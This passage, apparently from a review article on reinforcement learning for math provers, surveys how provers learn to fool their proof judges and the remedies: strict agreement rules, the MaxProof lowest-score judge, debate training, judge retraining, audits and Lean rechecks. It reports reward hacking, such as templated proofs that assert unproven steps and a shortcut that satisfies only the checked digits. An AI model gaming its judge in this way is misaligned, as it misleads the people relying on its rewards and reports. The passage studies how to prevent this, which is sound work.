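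Requiring stronger agreement helps more. A simple majority of five outputs improved the feedback model's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but requiring four of five improved it by 2.3. Requiring two different models to agree also helped. On proofs from the researchers' own prover, the feedback model alone accepted 22.8% of invalid proofs. Requiring the classifier's approval as well cut this to 11.6%, but it also reduced the share of valid proofs accepted from 89.9% to 85.1%.

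Judges of ordinary-language proofs can use the same rule. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if the judge accepts it in all eight readings, and Shao and colleagues continued their search until a proof passed all 64 readings. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) instead has the judge check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as the judge finds an error. Adding a fourth level, for eighths, brings the maximum to 15 checks, and badly flawed proofs usually need fewer.

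Repeated readings help much less if they miss the same errors. Suppose 9% of proofs are valid, and a proof passes only if the judge that accepts 97.4% of valid proofs and 18.8% of invalid ones accepts it in all four readings. If the readings were independent, nearly 99% of the proofs that passed would be valid. If half of the judge's false positives came from invalid proofs that it accepts every time, about 49% would be. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

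Another option is to reward a second model for finding the errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains two players to argue before a judge. With an ordinary judge, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Debate reduced this problem without a formal checker.

### MaxProof: a judge designed to reject

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary language. The team designed the model's judge after an earlier run went wrong.

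In that run, for the M2 generation of models, a single judge graded each proof against a marking scheme. Scores rose, but the proofs became nearly three times as long, settled into a fixed template, and asserted the hardest steps without proving them. An independent judge later checked 30 proofs that had received full marks and rated 5 correct, 15 partly correct and 10 incorrect.

MiniMax's blog post *MaxProof* counts the proofs that the training judge scored at least 0.7 out of 1 and an independent judge scored at most 0.3. Their share of all proofs rose gradually from 2.9% to 8.0%. Because this share is averaged over all proofs, it can look tolerable even when most of the proofs with full marks are flawed.

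The new judge has four layers:

1. Fixed rules give a score of 0 to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long.
2. A model removes standard openings, headings and similar decoration from the rest, so that a template earns nothing.
3. Three judges score the proof from 0 to 7. Two use a marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without one.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

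A proof with scores of 7, 7 and 2 therefore gets the lowest score, 2, instead of the average, 5.3. Chen and colleagues accept that this rejects some good proofs. Rejecting a good proof usually loses one attempt among many, but if a bad proof is accepted, training makes the prover more likely to produce it again.

The prover trains with a variant of GRPO that skips any problem on which all the attempts get nearly the same score. On such problems, dividing by the very small standard deviation would turn slight noise in the judge's scores into large advantages.

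M3 then learned two more skills, judging and repairing proofs, using the critiques written during training. To learn judging, it imitated the critique from whichever judge had given the lowest score, with 70% of its reward for describing the right errors and 30% for the verdict. To learn repair, it practiced on rejected proofs, and the same judges decided which repairs were good enough to train on. An error that all three judges overlook can therefore end up in M3's proofs, its judging and its repairs.

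At test time, one merged model performs every step of the search. It writes 32 proofs and grades each four times, keeping the lowest grade. In each of up to ten rounds, it picks up to four promising but different proofs and revises each twice, once to repair the reported errors and once to try a new route. The search stops early only if two proofs have full marks, because a single perfect grade could be a mistake. Finally, the four best proofs enter a knockout tournament. The whole search can involve up to 112 proofs and 448 gradings per problem.

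Both contests have six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42:

| | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no search | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs | 24 | 36 |
| Proofs chosen after the full search | 35 | 36 |
| Best proofs found | 35 | 40 |

The middle rows suggest that search helped differently on the two competitions. On the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), revision raised the best total from 24 to 35. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the first 32 proofs seem to have contained all 36 points already, so sampling and selection would explain the whole gain. Chen and colleagues argue that sampling alone would add far less, but they report no result for it. These figures need some caution because, according to the paper's notes, one of the USAMO problems needed revisions first, and it is odd that the best of 32 IMO proofs scored less than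 single attempts.

The other four USAMO points were lost in the final tournament, when a proof worth 2 points beat one worth 6 for the same problem, apparently because of its style.

Experts found that all nine chosen proofs with full marks were complete and correct. This is encouraging for a system without a formal checker, but nine successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28%. M3 also differs from M2 in many ways besides the lowest-score rule, so we can't tell from comparing them how much that rule contributed.

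The caution also had drawbacks. On one IMO problem, a perfect proof appeared in the first round, but the search continued until the ninth to find a second. On three of the easier IMO problems, M3 wrote correct but long case-by-case arguments that missed the central idea. Chen and colleagues think M3 had learned to argue in whatever way was easiest to defend.

### Retraining the judge

Conservative rules don't correct the judge's systematic errors, but retraining can if someone finds the misjudged proofs and labels them correctly.

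Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on text known to fool it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during a model's training fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false positives. But one round of retraining was not enough, because a new search found other text that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

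Retraining on the judge's own labels, as Shao and colleagues did in their last rounds, can't correct an error that the judge never detects. Labels from Lean could correct such errors, but Milikic and colleagues left testing this to future work.

### Rechecking what the judge accepts

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses to check whether they are correct. Their method calculates a change to the model's parameters that would make the audited errors less likely. Before applying the change, it removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

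One test of the method used a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The reward checked only the last two digits, and each prompt offered a shortcut that got just those two right. After ordinary training, 99.4% of responses were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The theoretical guarantee requires audits to cover every error the model makes. Auditing a quarter was probably enough here because one shortcut produced most of the errors, but a prover's errors are likely to be more varied.

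The amount of exact information needed to prevent collapse differs between studies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), giving the judge the right answer for 1% of prompts prevented a late collapse. In the experiments with planted errors, exact rewards on every tenth training step weren't enough. Preventing collapse took exact rewards on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

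The choice of what to check matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which exact labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random. The hybrid training of Milikic and colleagues used whichever Lean verdicts arrived first, so the judge is more likely to reward an invalid proof that takes Lean a long time to check.

With Lean, a training program can recheck every proof the judge accepts before giving a reward. If 9% of proofs are valid, the judge from the first table would pass 259 of 1,000 proofs to Lean, including 88 of the 90 valid ones. Lean would check about a quarter as many proofs as it would without the judge, and the prover would gain nothing by fooling the judge. The prover could still learn to avoid valid proofs that the judge wrongly rejects, so Lean should also check a sample of the rejections. Milikic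 and colleagues didn't train a prover this way. *Ax-Prover* (2025) uses Lean as a final check when searching for proofs, partly because its prover sometimes stops while errors remain.

Of these remedies, only exact rechecking of every accepted proof depends on a formal checker:

| Remedy | Lean proofs | Ordinary-language proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict acceptance or agreement | No Lean check needed | Works the same way |
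| Retraining the judge | Lean labels the new proofs | Experts or other models label them |
| Rechecking a sample | Lean checks the sample | Experts grade it, or a known answer gives a partial check |
| Rechecking every accepted proof | Lean checks them all | Requires a faithful translation into Lean |

Translating answers into a formal language can bring the errors back. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers to math problems into Lean and tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it approves are wrong. Even so, one model trained with rewards screened by this system averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it averaged when trained on known answers.
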